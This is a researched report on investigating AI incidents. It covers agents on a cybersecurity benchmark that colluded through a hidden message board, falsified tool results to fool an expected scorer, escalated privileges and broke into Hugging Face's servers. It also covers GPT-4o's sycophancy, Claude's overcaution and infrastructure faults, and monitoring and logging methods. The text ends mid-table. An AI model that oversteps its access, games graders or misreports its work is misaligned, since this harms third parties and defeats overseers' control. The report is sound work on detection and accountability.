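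In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents given one of these programs looked for other ways to pass. They found they could use a shared server for software packages to leave messages for each other and, later, to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they used leaked credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers.

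METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study risks from AI, sent three people to OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on a very large record of a system that nobody could run again.

### Building a trace from two sources

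One source was a copy of the part of the package server that the agents had used as a message board. It held about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", the agents' marker for messages. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After joining the fragments, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

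The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many transcripts contain several million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens.

A message shows what one agent told the others, but a transcript also shows what the agent had read and reasoned beforehand. Nothing in the record connected the messages to the transcripts, so the investigators had to build the links of a trace afterwards by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

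### Testing whether the record was complete

On the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss agents that organised others or helped prepare for the break-in. To measure what was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one.

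| Transcripts | Messages tested | Traced to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| about 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 |
| the same, searched more closely by OpenAI | the same 15 | 6 |
| the same, in a larger test by OpenAI | about 300 about the attack | 25% |
| about 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 99 |

Fifteen messages are too few for a reliable estimate, but the larger test has a margin of error of only about five percentage points. OpenAI estimated the share of activity in the first set at roughly 30%, after allowing for messages that the search failed to match.

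In mid-August OpenAI therefore supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. This time it included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. In the final test, the investigators traced 93 of the 100 sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to an agent but not to an action. Their breakdown adds up to 101, so one of the small counts must be wrong. They conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. One miss in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a true share of about 95%, so the sample alone doesn't quite support "well over".

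The additional transcripts changed the findings as well as the numbers. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified some entries in their own transcripts. A report based on only the first 285 transcripts would have overstated how trustworthy the record was.

The test starts from messages on one board, so it can't detect agents that only read the board or that communicated elsewhere. The investigators know that some agents communicated through other parts of the package server and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on the server. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

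### Missing times and lost activity

The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run, but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those timestamps in the time available. Without them, nobody could tell which agent had discovered something and which had copied it.

The investigators estimated when actions took place by using the moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a web server's reply. They spread the actions evenly between those moments. If an agent saw 14:00 at message 200 and 14:10 at message 300, they would date message 250 to 14:05. The estimate is wrong if one slow action took up most of the ten minutes.

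To check the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so this check provides little evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

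The timestamps are accurate enough to establish the overall course of the attack, but may not be accurate enough to show which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool result before the agent whose method spread across the board, but the investigators can't rule out that timestamp errors produced this order.

Other activity was missing from the transcripts altogether. The sandboxes were occasionally reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript, but not its messages on the board. One agent noted in its chain of thought that it was seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending. Some transcripts also stop too early. In three of the 100 sampled cases, the message appeared between half an hour and three and a half hours after its writer's transcript ended.

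Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Their calculation gave 7.5%, which they consider too high for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so readers can't check how they reached the lower estimate. Because some transcripts also end early, the record covers slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board.

### Entries that the agents had falsified

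The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flag for any task, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but many agents still looked for ways to make the transcript misrepresent what had happened.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain false tool results. The ones the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, and their preparation was visible in the same transcripts. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. Agents also tried to rewrite earlier log entries. They could alter copies of the log they could reach, but OpenAI stored the transcripts elsewhere, and the investigators found no successful changes to those transcripts.

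OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This claim is hard to reconcile with false results in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. It may mean only that no agent altered an entry after the system stored it, which would agree with what Wijk and colleagues found. But a false result logged as genuine misleads a reader as much as an altered entry does.

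### What a tamper-evident log could have proved

The message board was more exposed to tampering than the transcripts. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the server, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The agents could therefore have edited or deleted messages from the week before. The investigators thought this unlikely, because the attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. But they had no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not rule it out.

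A hash-chained log would have given them something firmer, because it calculates each fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

The chain exposes an intruder who can change only single entries, but one who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after the change so that the chain still looks intact.

An outside witness closes this gap. This is a separate organisation that regularly receives the latest fingerprint and stores it with the time. Suppose OpenAI had logged every write to the package server in a chain and sent a fingerprint to an auditor every hour. The auditor's copy from the evening of 13 July would match only the original entries up to that point, whatever rights the agents gained on 19 July. A fingerprint is short and unreadable, so the company could send it without revealing its research. Witnesses who compare their copies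 can also detect a company that shows different versions of its log to different auditors.

The chain proves only that the entries are the ones the system originally wrote. If an agent supplied a false tool result, the system would still give it a valid fingerprint. The chain also doesn't contain anything the software never recorded, such as messages on an outside service. If a reset erases entries before a fingerprint has reached the witness, the chain won't show that they are missing.

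Digital signatures have a similar limit. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had signed a total of 429 messages on the board. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key wrote the message, but not that the message is true. On the tens of thousands of unsigned messages, the sender's name was whatever the writer had entered.

To test whether an entry is true, an investigator needs a record from a system that the agent did not control. For example, if a transcript shows a request to another company's server, the investigator can check that server's log to see whether the request arrived.

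### A model that nobody could run

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, four days before it agreed the terms of the investigation, then encrypted the model and restricted access to it. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had broken into two companies' systems, including OpenAI's own, but it prevented the investigators from restarting an agent from a recorded step or resampling its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but its behaviour in the same situation would not show why the research model had acted as it did.

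OpenAI kept the model, so such experiments remain possible in principle, but they would be difficult even for someone with access to it. Each agent was reacting to messages from hundreds of others, and the recorded messages would no longer fit the conversation once the restarted agent posted something new.

The lack of replay matters most for working out what caused the behaviour. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, which make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. This fits the idea that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat. But agents also work longer on tasks they can't solve, and OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the board. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to give agents the same allowance on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

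OpenAI later ran one counterfactual experiment. It gave a model ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, and attempts to compromise infrastructure became more than 100 times rarer in preliminary tests. Because OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

### Reading with the help of a model that took part

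Reading 1,300 transcripts would take a person more than 30 working years, even at one million tokens each. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, with free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. These agents searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, rated each example and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then checked selected passages by hand. The figure of 700 participants comes from one of these searches.

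The analysis was often poor. One analysis agent left a large part of the data out of an early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent even suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

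GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but are not confident they would have noticed it. They add that reading so many transcripts in which agents collude might have made the model more inclined to protect those agents.

These weaknesses affect some findings much more than others. If the model reports that an agent falsified a result, a person can check the transcript, but a report that something never happened is harder to verify. For example, a search for agents that thought of alerting a human returned 10 passages. Only three to six were genuine, and none of the agents went on to raise an alarm. Agents probably did rarely consider alerting a human, since a search of the whole set found so few cases, but the exact number is unreliable because the same model overlooked falsified results elsewhere.

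Investigators could measure this weakness by planting known examples in the material. If the model found 15 of 20, they would know that it misses roughly a quarter of cases like those. They could also check its results with a second model from another developer, which would be less likely to share the first one's bias.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face, too, used a language model to analyse them. Commercial models refused to process the attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

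The logs showed which systems the attackers had entered but not who they were. Hugging Face wrongly suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions.

OpenAI held the transcripts but did not know that the agents had attacked another company. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later, a security tool reported unusual activity on OpenAI's systems, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) picks this out as his favourite detail. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's package server.

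The match between these credentials and names connected two records that neither company could fully interpret alone. It came a week after the attack had ended, and was possible only because both companies had kept the details. Singh, Cobbe and Norval had this kind of situation in mind when they argued for records that follow data between organisations.

The published accounts also differ in what readers can check. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short list. OpenAI's full report followed on 26 August. It covers the months before the attack, which Hugging Face could not have known about, and includes a dated table of events. But it contains no code excerpts and omits both the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference and the instructions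 that OpenAI gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes from Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face inferred from these actions that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their tasks, and OpenAI's report gives the same motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because they could already generate the flags and needed to make them look legitimate.

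Both motives would lead an agent to search Hugging Face for material about the benchmark, so its actions alone can't show which one it had. The chains of thought support the second. A chain of thought can omit what influenced a model, and nobody could test these by resampling, but the timing also supports the second motive because agents had confirmed that their flags were correct before they broke into Hugging Face.

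### The terms of access

OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed a list of seven questions. OpenAI itself added the question of whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents had attacked anyone else, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

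OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. As a safeguard, the two sides agreed that the investigators could always describe the terms of their access. The report also opens with a statement that no important redaction remains undisclosed.

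METR's wish to be invited back was a less visible influence on the report. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies' goodwill for this kind of access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader who believes them can still expect that doubtful wording was settled in OpenAI's favour more often than it would have been in a report by an independent authority. The NTSB also relied on Uber for data after the crash in Tempe, but it chose its own questions and did not need Uber's invitation to investigate the next crash.

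However, no law had given outsiders access to these transcripts, and OpenAI did respond to criticism. It paid for the larger analysis, invited the investigators back twice and supplied the missing transcripts after they showed how much was missing. The completeness test gave the investigators a number that OpenAI could verify, which was probably more persuasive than a general complaint about access.

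### The warnings from May to July

The months before the attack were mostly outside the scope of the investigation, so the account of them comes from OpenAI alone.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | one left a note on the package server asking others for a missing file | |
| 26 May | some reached the internet through the server | at about this time, an internal team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
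| 26 June | some gained administrator rights over the server | |
| 27 June | some scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | heavy activity made the server unavailable | the next day, responders discovered the break-in and took the server offline |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on a rebuilt server |
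| 8 July | some set up a new message board | |

OpenAI had recorded these events, and some of its staff had seen the message board six weeks before the attack. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the board's significance in early July, but it concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

When OpenAI later reviewed the chains of thought from one of the research model's training runs, it found warning signs that had developed over the run. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the share of serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. Tracking only the overall rate would have missed this change. Agents also probed the surrounding systems more often during the run, because doing so sometimes helped them complete their task and earn a reward.

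OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of chains of thought to training and evaluation. It claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is in effect a counterfactual replay that applies a new monitor to old transcripts. It doesn't require running the agents again, so it is possible even though the research model has been shut down.

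The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and the new message board had existed for about two and a half days when the first Hugging Face server disclosed data. An alert in the first day and a half would have been early enough. However, OpenAI gives no details of how it reached this conclusion, and the investigators did not check it. OpenAI also improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so their success on the same transcripts is weak evidence that they would catch the next incident. A convincing test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had not seen, and would count false alarms on ordinary runs. A monitor that wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms in a million runs.

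An early alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June the alert worked, and responders identified the evaluation and the message board, but the agents carried on. OpenAI's new procedure expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If that rule had applied in June, the alert about the network scan might have been enough to stop the run without any new monitor.

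## How GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's faulty answers escaped early detection

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote messages that would have alarmed anyone who read them. Faults in a chatbot can be harder to notice, because most of the affected answers look acceptable individually. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered people. For several weeks in August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers than usual. Both companies had tested their changes and later published accounts of what they had missed.

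OpenAI had trained a new version of its model, and the training produced behaviour the company did not want. Anthropic's models had not changed, but faults in the servers and software that ran them spoiled some answers.

### What changed in GPT-4o's training

Researchers call this kind of flattery *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated GPT-4o praised people, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A Reddit user wrote that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

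OpenAI updates GPT-4o by reinforcement learning, which favours answers that score highly on several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also contained changes to the use of memory and newer data. According to OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

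As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and two separate changes each add 0.15 points to the flattering answer. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.05, so each change passes its own test. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.10.

### Why the tests passed

| Check before release | Result | Why it did not stop the flattery |
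|---|---|---|
| automated tests of ability and personality | generally good | no release test measured sycophancy |
| safety tests | did not block the release | they mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| hands-on testing by experts | some thought the behaviour felt slightly off | nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |
| trial with a small number of users | people seemed to like the new version | people may like being flattered |

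OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release tests included none of this work. The company therefore had to weigh good figures against its testers' vague unease. It went with the figures and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which were also one of the new training signals. If training makes a model better at earning approval, its ratings will rise whether or not its answers improve. The average could therefore include flattery as a gain as well as dilute the fault, and a larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

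OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

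### A replay that would have measured flattery

OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same conversations and counted how often each agreed with the user, a counterfactual replay that changes only the model version. The conversations would have to include cases where the model should disagree, such as when a user plans to stop taking a medicine without asking a doctor.

A second test doesn't need an older version of the model. A tester describes a quarrel between two flatmates, first as one of them and then as the other. If the model's answer favors the speaker both times, its verdict depends on who is asking.

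Someone has to suspect flattery before running either test, and the expert testers' unease could have led OpenAI to suspect it. OpenAI could have collected the answers that bothered the testers and checked whether the new version produced similar answers more often than the old one.

Comparing April's update with the previous version would also have measured only the increase in flattery, because a frozen baseline keeps any faults the accepted version already had. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, which suggests that plenty of flattery remained after the update was rolled back.

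Other tools would have helped less. A tamper-evident log would have confirmed that the model had given the flattering answers, which nobody doubted, and exact re-execution would have reproduced them. A trace of one conversation would probably have shown nothing unusual, because a single encouraging answer can be appropriate.

To find out which training change caused GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI would need the experimental models from before it combined the changes. It tests many changes separately, so if it kept those models, it could run the same conversations on each.

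### Three faults at the same time

Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that affected different models on different parts of this system.

| Fault | Start | Models affected | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 to 18 September, depending on the service |
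| a wrong setting on Google chips made unsuitable tokens likely | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September at the latest |
| new code triggered a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 to 12 September for the first two |

The first fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misdirected. The share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

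Suppose a correct server scores 0.90 on some quality measure and a wrong one scores 0.60. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the overall average falls only to 0.898, which is easy to mistake for noise. At 16%, it falls to 0.852. Comparing the two types of server would have shown the 0.30 gap on the first day.

The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too. At a rate of 0.8%, 1,000 conversations of 50 messages each would include 400 misrouted messages. If these were spread at random, about a third of the conversations would contain at least one. If the routing were perfectly sticky, all 400 would fall in eight conversations, and the other 992 would be normal. A few users would then complain strongly, while nearly everyone else would notice no change.

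The overlapping faults made the complaints harder to interpret. In late August, Sonnet 4 users could have encountered the first fault or the second, and perhaps the third, while Opus 4.1 users could have encountered only the second. Complaints increased on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a load-balancing change that seemed ordinary. Its regular tests did not reveal the decline either, partly because Claude often reaches a correct result despite an isolated mistake.

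Anthropic therefore diagnosed the faults in stages. On 9 September Willison (2025) quoted a notice from the company that listed the fault affecting Haiku 3.5 as resolved. Three days later Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025).

### Reproducing the compiler bug

The third fault was in the step that keeps only the most probable candidates for the next token before one is drawn at random. Suppose the candidates after "The capital of France is" are "Paris" with a probability of 0.97, "Lyon" with 0.02 and "a" with 0.01. If the software drops "Paris" by mistake, it writes "Lyon" two times out of three, even though the model calculated the probabilities correctly.

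In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature 0, and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities with 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for Google's chips, made some steps run with 32 bits. Different steps could therefore produce different most probable tokens. In August 2025 the engineers corrected this and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens.

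That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The results also depended on which operations ran before and after it. Switching on debugging tools could change the results too, which made inspection unreliable. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so re-running a user's prompt on a lightly loaded test server might not have reproduced the error.

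The engineers reproduced the bug in a small program that ran only the faulty operation. The program gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so they could show the compiler's developers that the error arose on Google's chips. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as a precaution.

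### Which records would have helped Anthropic

For the routing fault, the most useful record would have linked each request to the server that handled it and to some sign of quality, such as a user's rating. Anthropic later calculated how many requests had gone to the wrong servers, so it could evidently recover the routing. By its own account, it lacked a clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. Regular test questions could also have exposed the fault if they were sent through the same route as customers' requests, but not if they were sent straight to a correct server. Anthropic now plans to run such tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

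The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Software could have counted such answers by model and chip without anyone reading the conversations. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before each release.

Replaying saved conversations would have helped least with the third fault, because a saved conversation would show the strange word but not the calculation that lost the right one. The company could store the model's scores for a small sample of tokens and repeat the selection on another type of processor, which would not require the user's text.

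### Privacy and the evidence in conversations

Anthropic says its privacy rules slowed the investigation. The rules limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not freely examine the failures they needed to reproduce.

There are good reasons for such limits. OpenAI observes that people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and programmers may give an agent their employer's unpublished code. An employee allowed to search every conversation for a bug could use the same access to look up a former partner or a competitor. A company can't undo the disclosure of someone's illness, whereas it can still repair a model after a few weeks. People who expect strangers to read their messages may also leave out important facts, which would make the answers worse and the records less representative.

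The simplest partial remedy is to let users submit a conversation. Anthropic says specific reports from users helped it isolate Claude's faults. A report is more useful if the software attaches the server, model version and batch size, which users can't see. But users have to notice the problem and mind it. They are more likely to report a Thai word in an English sentence than an answer that tells them they are right, so user reports would have worked better for Claude's faults than for GPT-4o's flattery.

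Aggregated analysis can cover conversations that nobody reports. Software classifies the conversations and gives engineers only totals, such as the share of answers with unexpected characters on each type of server. It could also count how often each version agrees with users, though it would sometimes be wrong about whether the agreement was deserved. The method finds only what someone has decided to count, and totals for very small groups can still identify people.

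A company can also let engineers read a restricted sample of conversations and delete it soon afterwards. Short retention limits the damage from a leak, but a fault can go unnoticed for longer than the conversations are kept. If the company kept them for 14 days, an investigation starting on 29 August could go back only to 15 August, ten days after the routing fault began. Keeping them for 30 days would let investigators compare conversations from before and after the fault began. The company can also delete the text early and keep the totals for longer, subject to the legal limits on storing personal data.

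Privacy explains only part of the delay at Anthropic, because the routing fault and the stray characters both left signs that software could have counted without anyone reading a conversation.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026 after Anthropic's next major investigation, attributes complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the program around the model.

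| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| less reasoning by default, to reduce waiting | 4 March | 7 April | users found the agent less intelligent |
| removal of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | a bug made the agent forgetful and repetitive |
| an instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | coding quality fell |

The first was a deliberate compromise that users disliked, the second was a programming error, and the third was a deliberate change with an unexpected side effect. Tests that called the model directly would have missed all three.

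The second change was supposed to discard old reasoning once, when someone returned after a break, but a bug made the program keep discarding it with every later request. The number of reasoning blocks in successive requests should have grown from one to two to three, but it stayed at one. A transcript of everything the agent had written could look normal, because the agent had produced the missing reasoning but no longer received it. A trace of each complete request would have revealed the fault, and so would a count of the reasoning blocks, which contains no private text.

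Staff did not see the problem at first because two unrelated experiments, one of them internal to the company, made it hard to reproduce. The bug also passed human and automated code reviews. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change and included the related code. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on the newer Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This counterfactual replay of the review covered only one known bug and did not measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

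The third change was an instruction for the agent to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They reversed the change immediately.

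In 2025 Anthropic struggled to connect complaints with particular changes. By April 2026 it could undo a single line of these instructions and measure the difference, and it now promises to test every change to them on each model. It is also introducing larger changes gradually and having more staff use the public version.

Detection improved less. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes symptoms that varied with when people used the program and which features they used, much as in 2025. Anthropic again had difficulty distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation and again credited users with making the diagnosis possible.

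OpenAI has also changed its practice. In 2025 it promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In October 2026 it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to make it less flattering, and published a comparison with the version from three weeks earlier. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures and that its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. However, OpenAI's announcement included no comparative results for flattery.

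### Changes that users cannot identify

In June 2026 Anthropic deliberately limited how well Claude Fable 5 could help with some AI research. The model's system card disclosed the limits, but Anthropic did not tell users when they affected their requests. Anthropic withdrew the hidden limits within days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it called them the wrong compromise and said it would visibly route such requests to another model instead.

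In November users again accused Claude of sabotaging long machine-learning projects. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied training Claude to do this. The company attributed some of the complaints to overcaution, in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them when they no longer help. It was still working on a fix.

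Asking the model doesn't settle why its answers were faulty. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, argues that a model's apology is not evidence of anything, which fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it had added two numbers. A better test would be to restore the task to an earlier step, delete the rule Claude had made up, and check whether the work improved. To rule out a hidden limit, users would also need a trace listing every safeguard applied to their request, which only Anthropic could supply.

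### A habit that grew with each version

The faults in Claude began on particular days, so engineers could look for what had changed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a ChatGPT habit that developed over several versions. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, usually in harmless metaphors. OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming at the time, but the habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4.

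Grouping ChatGPT's answers by personality setting showed where the goblin mentions came from. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions, making them about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in others. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers containing those words higher.

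The habit of mentioning goblins also spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality, possibly because OpenAI reused some of the model's own answers as training examples. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Even without the Nerdy personality, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

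## Replaying past cases to detect gradual change

A company can measure a habit that grows over several model versions, such as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, by giving every version the same past cases and counting the unwanted answers. This is a counterfactual replay where only the model changes. OpenAI has replayed enough real ChatGPT conversations this way to show how well the method predicts a model's behaviour after release.

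### Old conversations, a new model

OpenAI researchers described the method in December 2025 and called it production evaluations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it with conversations from four GPT-5 series models. The method has five steps.

1. Software draws recent ChatGPT conversations at random, removes identifying data and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
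2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated search looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A language model with fixed instructions grades the replies for each listed kind, and the share of failures becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the other three models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about finished work. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts may be wrong for those groups.

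The search for unlisted misbehaviour was tested on one known case. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. Williams and colleagues ran the search after the release, but report that it would have found this behaviour beforehand. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study, so finding it was an easy test.

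The search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new misbehaviour. To work out what this rules out, the researchers assumed that the search never misses a behaviour that occurs at least 10 times in the sample. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and would have a 99.5% chance of occurring at least 10 times. If the assumption holds, new misbehaviour above that rate is unlikely. At that rate, a service that writes a billion replies would still produce about 29,000 bad ones.

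OpenAI also looks for unlisted faults by having language models search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsens, then asking them whether ChatGPT caused it. This could catch faults that annoy people, but it might well miss flattery like GPT-4o's, which many people enjoyed.

### How good the forecasts were

Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate in real use. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, for example, these forecasts would fall between 6.7 and 15. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

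| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
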